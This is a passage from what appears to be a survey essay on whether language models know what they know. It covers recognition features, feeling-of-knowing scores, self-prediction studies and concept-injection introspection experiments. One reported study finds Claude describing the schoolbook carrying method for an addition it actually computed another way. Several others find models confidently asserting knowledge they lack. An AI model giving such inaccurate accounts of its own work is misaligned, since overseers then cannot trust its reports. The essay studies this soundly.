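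Utility has no such counterpart. Training with rewards makes successful behaviour more likely by changing the same weights, without attaching a separate score to any fact or method.

### Features that respond to familiar names

A process-state buffer would signal to the agent that something seems familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They prompted the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if a model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they excluded the rest.

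They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into many features, each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable property of the text. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One known-name feature responded to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, while its unknown-name counterpart responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and a non-existent film, "20 Angry Men".

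To find out whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues altered them while a chat version of the smaller model answered questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The features were present before chat training, which suggests that this training taught the model to decline questions partly by reusing recognition it already had.

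The unknown-name feature also made later parts of the network attend less to the name, where they normally find the facts. This effect resembles the hidden version of Soar's recognition signal, which can prevent a pointless search without the agent reasoning about it. The alterations were large, about twice the normal size of the activations in those layers, and had weaker effects in larger models. The features are therefore unlikely to fully determine whether a model answers.

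Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features for known entities suppress that default. For example, the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

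The same mechanism can fail without any interference. If the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person, the known-entity features may still suppress the default, and the model gives a plausible guess. For example, the model named a famous paper that Andrej Karpathy didn't write when asked for a paper by the AI researcher, although it declined to answer the same question about a less well-known researcher. Reder and Ritter's participants made a similar mistake when familiar numbers led them to try to recall answers they had never learned.

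These features respond to the name, but whether the model can answer also depends on the question. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for features whose activity, before the model begins to answer, differs between questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong. The best one in a small Gemma model separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. This feature was also active in ordinary text about things nobody knew, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

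The model's statements about its own knowledge were less informative and depended little on the recognition signal, although its refusals depended heavily on it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the recognition features shifted these answers only slightly.

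### What a model's feeling of knowing responds to

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied these statements in more detail. They ask a model whether it can answer a question correctly, and calculate a score from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The term "feeling of knowing" here refers only to the function of this judgment and does not imply that the model feels anything.

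They used causal tracing to locate the judgment in the network. They corrupted the part of the question that names its subject, which disrupts the judgment, and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the judgment back, that layer carries information the judgment depends on. In Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, restoration had the strongest effect about two-thirds of the way through the network. In the 7B model (seven billion weights), the effect peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 for all six wordings they tried.

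Factual recall seems to happen earlier, about one-third of the way through the network, but Fu and colleagues take that figure from previous research and did not measure it in their own models. Their training results do support this order. Teaching the 7B model facts mainly changed its early and middle layers, while teaching it to judge its knowledge mainly changed the late ones. The order also fits Koriat's account, in which people judge their knowledge from the results of a search. But a model also has to prepare the word "yes" or "no" near the end of the network, so the late peak alone doesn't establish that it has a separate monitor. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the peak's location depends on the prompt and on how they intervene.

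Their most revealing experiments varied the text that came before each question. They used 1,460 trivia questions to test a version of the 7B model that they had already trained to judge its knowledge. They removed any added text that contained the correct answer.

| Text before the question | Average score | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
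| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

Incorrect sentences on the right topic produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy. Wrong letters had a similar effect on the students in Koriat's study. Unrelated words cut the score by more than two-thirds, although the model answered slightly more questions correctly.

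The model's own wrong answers could also raise its confidence. Fu and colleagues collected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. Its average score was 0.41 on the questions where its wrong answers varied most and 0.81 on those where it gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Someone who used either the score or the consistency of the answers to judge whether the model was right would be most misled when it repeated the same wrong answer.

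The score became much more useful as the model worked through a problem. On 440 mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.60 when the model had only the question, 0.74 with three-quarters of its reasoning, and 0.91 with all of it. An engineer who asks for an estimate before the work begins would therefore get the score at its least informative.

### How learning new facts affects self-judgment

If an agent's self-knowledge came from directly checking its memory, learning new facts would automatically update that self-knowledge. Fu and colleagues tested whether this happens in language models. They trained seven models on the answers to trivia questions and measured accuracy and AUROC on held-out questions. They also tested the effect of following the factual training with training on the yes/no judgment.

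| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after facts | AUROC before | AUROC after facts | AUROC after facts, then judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
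| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

After the training, accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six. The 3B model gained 12 percentage points of accuracy and lost almost all its ability to tell which questions it could answer. It denied being able to answer 86% of the questions it would get right, up from 68%. The 32B model erred in the other direction, claiming that it could answer 73% of the questions it would get wrong, up from 62%.

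The factual training rewarded correct answers and did not train the models to revise their judgments. Further training on the judgment raised every model's AUROC above its original level and kept most of the gain in accuracy (last column), which suggests that the information needed for a better judgment was still available.

In a separate experiment with the 7B model, ordinary factual training raised accuracy from 68.0% to 87.4% on the questions used in training but lowered it from 67.2% to 54.6% on others. On those other questions, the yes/no score's AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.519. The probability of the model's answer, which is the closest thing a language model has to metadata, also became a poor guide, with its AUROC falling from 0.730 to 0.541.

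The effect was smaller when Fu and colleagues edited 200 facts directly into a model's weights. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, and AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

### Training the judgment to follow the knowledge

Fu and colleagues propose a remedy in three stages:

1. **Correct the model's own answers.** The model answers each question many times. If it writes that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the program replaces only her name with Jane Austen's and trains the model only on the correction. This disturbs the rest of its behaviour less than training on ready-made answers. The program also saves several versions of the model as its knowledge grows.
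2. **Train the judgment on every saved version.** A separate set of adjustable weights learns to predict whether each version will answer a question correctly. The right prediction for the same question can change from "no" to "yes" between versions, so the judgment has to depend on the model's current knowledge and can't simply memorise which questions are hard.
3. **Reward the judgment and the answer together.** The model reasons briefly, states whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. It gains 2 points for claiming to know and being right, and loses 2 for claiming knowledge it lacks and being wrong. It gains 0.5 for a valid explanation of why it can't answer, and loses 1 for declining a question it could have answered.

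Leaving aside small adjustments for format and length, a model with these rewards should claim to know whenever its chance of being right is above about 45%. The results for the 7B model on questions outside the training set were:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Claimed it could answer, among questions it got wrong | Denied it could answer, among questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68% | 12% |
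| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60% | 28% |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 48% | 19% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43% | 18% |

On the questions used in training, accuracy reached 96.1% and AUROC 0.817. Most of the improvement in AUROC came from the second stage. Even after the first stage, which preserved accuracy, the model's judgment of what it could answer was worse than the original model's. The finished model still gave a "yes" for 43% of the questions it got wrong, so a "yes" was weak evidence that it could answer correctly.

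The remedy is best understood as a way to prevent damage from an update. An existing confidence-training method already reached an AUROC of 0.810 with the original model, without any update, though it lowered accuracy to 62.2%.

The judgment also needs to be retrained whenever the model's knowledge changes. When Fu and colleagues updated the model three times but trained the judgment only after the first update, AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754. By the third round, the model rated 75% of the questions it got wrong as answerable. When they retrained the judgment after each update, AUROC stayed near 0.80 and the share of wrongly answered questions rated as answerable fell to about 20%.

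Judgment training does not work for every model. After training, two older LLaMA-2 models still had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Fu and colleagues also tested the full remedy only on short factual questions, so it may not help an agent judge whether it can repair software.

### Describing a method the model did not use

A model can perform a task well and still describe its method wrongly. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

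Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic in a single step. Nothing in that process would necessarily connect the explanation to the calculation. This is clear evidence that a model can fluently describe a method it didn't use, though it is only one traced example in an older model, and the tracing tools capture only a fraction of a model's computation.

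The model can be wrong about its method and still be right about what it can do. If someone had asked whether it could add 36 and 59, "yes" would have been correct. Polanyi's cyclist is likewise right that she can ride, even though her theory of balance is false. An agent needs information about its own processing to report its method correctly, but to report an ability it needs only some reliable sign of success, such as a memory of having succeeded before.

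A correct report may also have no connection to the agent's internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models. The description may be accurate only because training taught the model to say so. A model could similarly learn to report that it is good at arithmetic. The report would be useful while it stayed true, but it might not change if later training damaged the skill.

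The engineer with the authentication bug should therefore judge the 72% separately from the second agent's reasons for it. Those reasons may be the kind engineers usually give, regardless of what produced the number, so how convincing they are may not show whether the estimate is good.

### Reading a model's knowledge from outside

The most ambitious recent attempt to read a model's unspoken concepts is the Jacobian lens, a tool that Anthropic's researchers introduced in July 2026. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activations that tends to make the model say that word at some later point. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the central calculation for each layer:

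J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here J is a matrix, unrelated to Fu and colleagues' score. It represents how a small change in the activations at one layer, h(layer), affects those at the final layer, h(final). J is averaged over the current and later positions in a thousand texts, so it captures what a pattern of activations tends to make the model say across texts, not just in one. Multiplying the current activations by J and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words.

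When Claude read code containing a bug that nobody had pointed out, "ERROR" appeared on the list. When researchers asked it to think of a sport without naming it, the list contained "soccer", and the model then answered "soccer". After they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby. The report therefore depended on the pattern the lens had found.

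Much of the model's skill does not depend on the patterns it can report. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, using knowledge separate from what it could report. When researchers removed the most active reportable patterns, Claude remained fluent and could still find facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning problems fell almost to zero.

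Outside readings and self-reports agree to very different degrees, depending on the subject:

| What the researchers wanted to know | Outside reading | The model's own report | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport has it silently chosen? | "Soccer" | "Soccer" | Anthropic |
| Does it know this name? | Features separate known from unknown names | Leans towards "yes" even for unknown names | Ferrando and colleagues |
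| Can it answer this question? | Answer probability: AUROC 0.730 | Yes/no score: AUROC 0.688 | Fu and colleagues |
| When did it learn about this person? | Over 90% accuracy for first set or last | About 80% accuracy, after special training | Krasheninnikov and colleagues |
| How did it add 36 and 59? | Two parallel calculations | The schoolbook method | Anthropic |

The model is best at reporting a concept that is active in the reportable part of its processing, and worst at reporting a method. Its reports about what it knows fall in between. Its activations contain useful information about what it knows, but an ordinary self-report leaves some of that information out.

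Part of that gap arises because a probe learns from thousands of examples labelled by researchers, while a model answering a question about itself has had no such training. Experiments by Fu and colleagues show that similar training can improve self-reports considerably. This may help explain why the studies surveyed by Liu and colleagues conflict, with some reporting signs of metacognition in language models and others finding that the models' confidence judgments are far from effective.

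Outside tools also fall well short of omniscient metareasoning. A probe or feature can indicate whether a model recognises a person only after a prompt mentions that person, and the Jacobian lens shows what a model is disposed to say about the text it is processing. To find out what a model knows about Portugal, researchers still have to ask about one thing at a time. These tools also require access to the model's activations, which engineers who rent a commercial coding agent usually don't have.

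## Controlled tests of whether models have privileged access to their own states

Fu and colleagues trained models to judge more accurately which questions they could answer, but this improvement doesn't show that the models learned about themselves. Some questions are hard for almost every model, so a different model might have learned to make the same judgments from the same examples. Researchers therefore test whether a model's self-reports contain anything that an outsider couldn't work out.

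### Three standards for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan require only that a self-report be accurate and caused by the state it describes. Song and colleagues also require privileged access, an advantage over any outsider who uses no more computation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require privileged access and add that the report must come from a second-order representation, one that represents something about the model's other representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

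Singh and colleagues compare this to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Every language model uses its activations but may not represent them as its own activations. For example, a simple rule could make a model output "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size. These reports might be very reliable even though the model would not represent the alteration as an alteration.

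Here is how the standards apply to five cases, if the outsider can see only the model's text:

| What happens | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model invents a writing process for its poem | fails | fails | fails |
| A model infers its sampling temperature from its own sentences | passes | fails | fails |
| A model silently works out its answer to a question and reports the second letter | passes | passes | fails |
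| A size detector makes a model say that its activations were altered | passes | passes | fails |
| A model represents its answer as a guess and says that it guessed | passes | passes | passes |

The silent answer passes Song and colleagues' test only if the outsider cannot run the model. An outsider who can run it could ask the question and read the second letter with no more computation than the silent answer takes.

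The standard Singh and colleagues propose is the hardest to test, because a second-order process and a simpler one can produce identical reports. They admit they have no direct test for it. They would be more persuaded if the supposed representation responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, and if the model also used it for other purposes, such as hedging its answers.

### Predicting one's own answers

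In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and asked for a property of the answer they would give, such as its second character. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a different model on the same examples, so that both had the same evidence about the model they were predicting.

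Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour from 32.6% to 49.4%. In one comparison, a model predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than another model trained on the same examples predicted it, so the examples alone can't explain the gap. Even after training, GPT-4o's predictions were wrong about half the time, and the method failed when models had to predict properties of long outputs.

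Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own answers by simulating itself. Asked for the second character of its answer about the capital of Portugal, the model can work out "Lisbon" internally and report "i". Singh and colleagues accept that this gives the model information that the other model lacks, but they see nothing second-order in it. In the online discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a sceptic proposed a simpler explanation, that the fine-tuned model ignores the hypothetical and just answers "what is the second character of the answer?" The reply was that a model which gets this right even where its answers differ from other models' has shown at least minimal introspection. The two sides disagree more about whether to call this introspection than about what the model does.

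Simulation would also explain the failures on long outputs, since a model cannot work out a whole essay before it produces the first word. A software repair is longer still, and how it goes depends on test results the model hasn't seen, so silent simulation would be of little help in forecasting one.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises a different objection. The two models in such a comparison differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one may predict itself better without any special access.

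Later attempts have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of about eight billion weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Training helped considerably, but each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. A more positive result comes from *Introspective Coupling*, in which Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the models they were supposed to explain. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour throughout training.

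Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose things like condos and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person gave different weights to five attributes. The experimenters drew these weights at random and never stated them, so the models had to learn them from examples of choices.

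The models later reported how heavily they weighted each attribute, and these reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The original models' guesses correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the models could not have got their answers from common sense about what people want. The models made their choices and their reports in separate contexts, so they could not infer the weights from their own choices. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new kinds of choice.

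Like an ability, weights such as these are a standing property of the model, so this experiment is more relevant to capability than most. But the models may have stored a fact about their preferences during training and retrieved it. An outsider could also estimate the weights statistically from enough of the models' choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

### Temperature and grammar

Song and colleagues tested models' reports of their own sampling temperature, the example that Comșa and Shanahan had accepted. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. They tried 21 temperatures from 0 to 2.

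Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after being told to write a crazy sentence and a low one after being told to write a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four models also reported a high temperature more often when writing about the fictional creatures than when writing about elephants.

Song and colleagues then kept the sentences from the lowest and highest temperature settings and showed them, with their prompts, to all four models. The models that had written the sentences judged the temperature no better than the others did, and neither group did better than chance. The temperature example therefore fails the stricter standard, and in these models it hardly meets Comșa and Shanahan's own requirement of accuracy.

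The language experiments had a firmer measure of what was inside the model. Song, Mahowald and Hu used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, with only one of them grammatical, as in "the keys are lost" and "the keys is lost". For each pair they computed two scores:

direct score = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

reported score = log P(the model picks sentence 1) − log P(the model picks sentence 2)

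The direct score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences, so it reflects what the model has learned about the language. The reported score comes from the model's answer to a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its reported scores should match its own direct scores better than they match another model's.

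A model's reported scores could match its own direct scores even without self-knowledge, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. To check for this, the study included near-twins among its 21 open models. These were versions of the same model trained from different random starting numbers. Suppose a model's reported scores had a correlation of 0.4 with its own direct scores and 0.2 with an unrelated model's. This would look like self-knowledge, unless the correlation with its near-twin's direct scores was also 0.4.

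The models did well on the task by both measures, but the two measures often disagreed about which sentence was better, with a kappa of about 0.25 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's reports predicted its own direct scores no better than model similarity alone would predict. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, led to the same conclusion.

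These models had no training in self-prediction, whereas Binder and colleagues' models did, so the results don't contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that a model without such training may answer questions about grammar well without using the knowledge it uses to write.

### Reading and controlling activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tried to test directly whether a model can access its own activations. They took sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", recorded the model's activations for each, and reduced those activations to one of two labels. One way of assigning the labels used a classifier that separated morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. The model then saw a list of labeled sentences and had to predict the labels of new ones. It did well, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

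Singh and colleagues tested whether a model could get the answer from the sentences alone. They shuffled the moral labels before building the classifier, so that it picked out an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentence. A model that could read its activations should still have been able to learn this pattern, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

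In another version of the task, simple classifiers matched or beat the models. These classifiers were trained on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. The same happened in a test where models had to predict how strongly they would hold to a fact when the prompt contradicted it. With three possible labels, the models scored between 42% and 54%, while classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored between 50% and 57%.

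Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations when asked to produce a sentence with a particular label. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could do this without access to its activations, by writing a sentence about something kind. The paper introduces a stricter test based on neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score that depends on it.

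In their version, the model had to repeat one sentence 50 times and try to raise its score each time. A classifier computed the score from the model's activations, for example from how positive the sentence appeared to be. The score rose with positivity in some sessions, fell with it in others, and was random in the rest. The model never learned the rule, and because the sentence stayed the same, it could not raise its score by writing something more cheerful.

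If the models could control their activations, positivity should have risen in the sessions that rewarded it and fallen in those that penalised it. In the middle layer, it rose in all three kinds of session. Across four open models and three sets of sentences, some differences were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. The score was also noisy, as the classifiers were right only 73% of the time on average. A model that can't control a state might still be able to report it, so this result is evidence against only one form of metacognition.

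Models do have a clear advantage in describing their own activations when researchers train them for the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that an interpreter built from the model under study usually works better than one built from another model. Singh and colleagues think this follows from the design of the networks, because a model's activations are already in the form it processes, while another model has to learn to translate them.

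### Planting a concept in the activations

Lindsey used a method that changes a model's activations in a way the experimenter knows about but an outsider who sees only the text cannot detect. To find the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread", the experimenter records the model's activations while asking it to talk about bread, then subtracts its average activations for other words. Adding this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation introduces the concept without changing the text.

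Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To succeed, a model had to name the concept and report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have detected the injection by reading its own reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

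A "yes" was therefore much more informative than a "no". If half of all trials contain an injection and the model detects 20% of them without false alarms, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. This performance corresponds to an AUROC of 0.6.

An injection might simply have made the model more inclined to say "yes". Lindsey checked this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, and the injections did not produce more affirmative answers. Injecting random patterns worked much less well than injecting concepts, succeeding on only 9 of 100 trials even at much greater strength. Models that had not been through the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, gave many false alarms and did no better than chance.

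The results also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to recognise the concept in just 2 of 50 replies. In other failures, the model denied the injection while showing its effects. After an injection of "ocean", it said it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

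Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can recognise its own actions, which an agent must do to learn from its record. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text, and by changing those activations the experimenter could give it a false belief about what it had done.

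Lindsey describes models' introspective ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and stresses that models usually fail. The experiments also don't directly establish that models have the second-order representation that Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires. Models may have invented many of the details in their successful replies, such as how the injected thought felt.

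### Mistaking a strange prompt for a planted concept

In Lindsey's experiment, something was unusual only on the trials where the model's activations had been changed, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would have scored the same as one that could detect the change to its activations. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials with a strange prompt but no injection into the activations. For instance, they told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it wanted to say related to sushi.

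They tested five open models. The table gives the share of trials on which three of them reported an injection when the only alternative was to report nothing:

| Model | Nothing changed | Activations changed | Prompt manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt was strange but nothing had been injected as when there was a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B came closest to reproducing Lindsey's pattern, but they also reported injections when only the prompt was strange. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in any condition.

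Singh and colleagues then gave the models the option of answering that the prompt had been manipulated. This didn't help them tell injections from prompt manipulation. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B labelled real injections as injections 40% of the time and as prompt manipulation 38% of the time.

This is good evidence that success on the original task can come from a general sensitivity to anything odd, but it does not establish that models have no better access to their own states. Singh and colleagues say that training could probably teach models to separate the two kinds of trial, but that this would still not prove the models have a second-order representation. They could not test the Claude models. They also injected concepts very early in the network, because the models detected them best there. In Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best about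 two-thirds of the way through. A change so close to the input may resemble a change in the words more than a later one would, which could have made their test harder.

### What the models detect

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%, counting only coherent replies. Neither gave a false alarm in 80 total trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

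When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partly perceived the planted concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, but they tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. A guess may be right only because the planted concept makes the model more likely to say that word.

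The control questions show that even detection is fragile. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it gave either of these false answers, so some real detection remained.

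*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Soon after the injection, some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress features in later layers that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names suppress a default refusal. Gemma names the concept using mostly separate components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account.

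A simple bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. If a single direction in the activations pushed the model towards "yes", the model should never detect the exact opposite of a pattern it can detect. Macar and colleagues tested 1,000 patterns built from pairs of easily detected concepts, and the model detected both the pattern and its opposite for 23% of them. They also examined a model whose developers had released versions from every stage of training. Real detection first appeared after a stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, although nothing in that stage was designed to teach detection.

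Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%, which improved AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.78. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar effect through prompting alone. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported only 0.3% of injections, though its activations contained clear signs of them. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

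Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also think their model could identify which concept they had planted. Its responses carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been planted, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this measure doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to say it.

Asking a model where an injection occurred, rather than whether one occurred, avoids a bias towards "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) shows why small models need this kind of test. In Llama 3.1 8B, injections raised the probability of "yes" almost equally for the question about injected thoughts and for factual questions whose answer was no. When models had to say which of several sentences had received the injection, those with one billion weights did no better than chance, while those with at least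 two or three billion generally succeeded.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this test designed to answer the critics. The prompt lists ten words, and the experimenters either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing. The model must answer with the label of the affected word or "none", and only its first token counts.

| Model | Named the right position (chance is 10%) | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
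|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

When Zou and colleagues put the concept's name into the list without injecting anything, the models rarely pointed to it, so a visibly odd word was not enough to produce these results. Injecting random patterns of the same size didn't produce them either. The researchers also found one or two components in each model that help select the position. When they redirected the attention of these components to a different word, the model tended to point to that word instead.

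The text is identical wherever the injection goes, so someone reading it could only guess the location. This makes the result solid evidence of privileged access in a narrow sense. The accuracy figures are inflated, however, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. They also count detecting an internal anomaly as a form of introspection if the report has the right causes. Singh and colleagues deny this, and more accurate detection won't settle the disagreement.

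### How much this bears on capability

A model could pass every injection test without knowing which repairs it will complete, because detecting a concept injected into its activations only gives it information about its present state. Such injections don't occur in an agent's ordinary work, and a difficult repair need not produce anything that resembles one.

The more relevant test compares how well a model and an outsider predict whether the model will be right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) ran this test on a large collection of exam questions, training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own correctness and each other's. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, partly because Qwen's greater knowledge helped it spot Llama's mistakes. But even when the models saw the questions without the answers, there was little sign that either had special knowledge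 of itself.

Such comparisons can miss real self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose two models agree in this way on 90 of 100 questions. If one predicted the other's results from its own, it would be right 90% of the time, and private knowledge could make a difference on only the other ten questions. Those ten may still matter to someone choosing between the two models. For example, one model might recognise a library that the other has never encountered, and its internal signals of familiarity would then carry information that the other model's lacked.

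The engineer can use an accurate forecast whether or not it comes from privileged access, but a different model may give her a better one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would show particular behaviours. When they had only a general description of the behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they could also see measurements of their past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the models' behaviour from the same measurements, reached 0.28.

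## Experiments in which models predict their own success

The simplest way to test whether a model can predict its own success is to ask for a forecast and then have it attempt the task. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) did this for question answering. It measured P(IK), the "probability that I know", and found that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to agents with P(IS), the "probability that I succeed".

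Predicting success at a repair requires more than knowing what the model has stored. An early mistake may not matter if a test exposes it, and a sound plan may fail because of a file the agent never opened. The agent also has to anticipate later events, including its own decisions, and its forecast may get better or worse as the work goes on. Researchers have therefore asked agents for forecasts before, during and after the work.

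### Forecasts before the work

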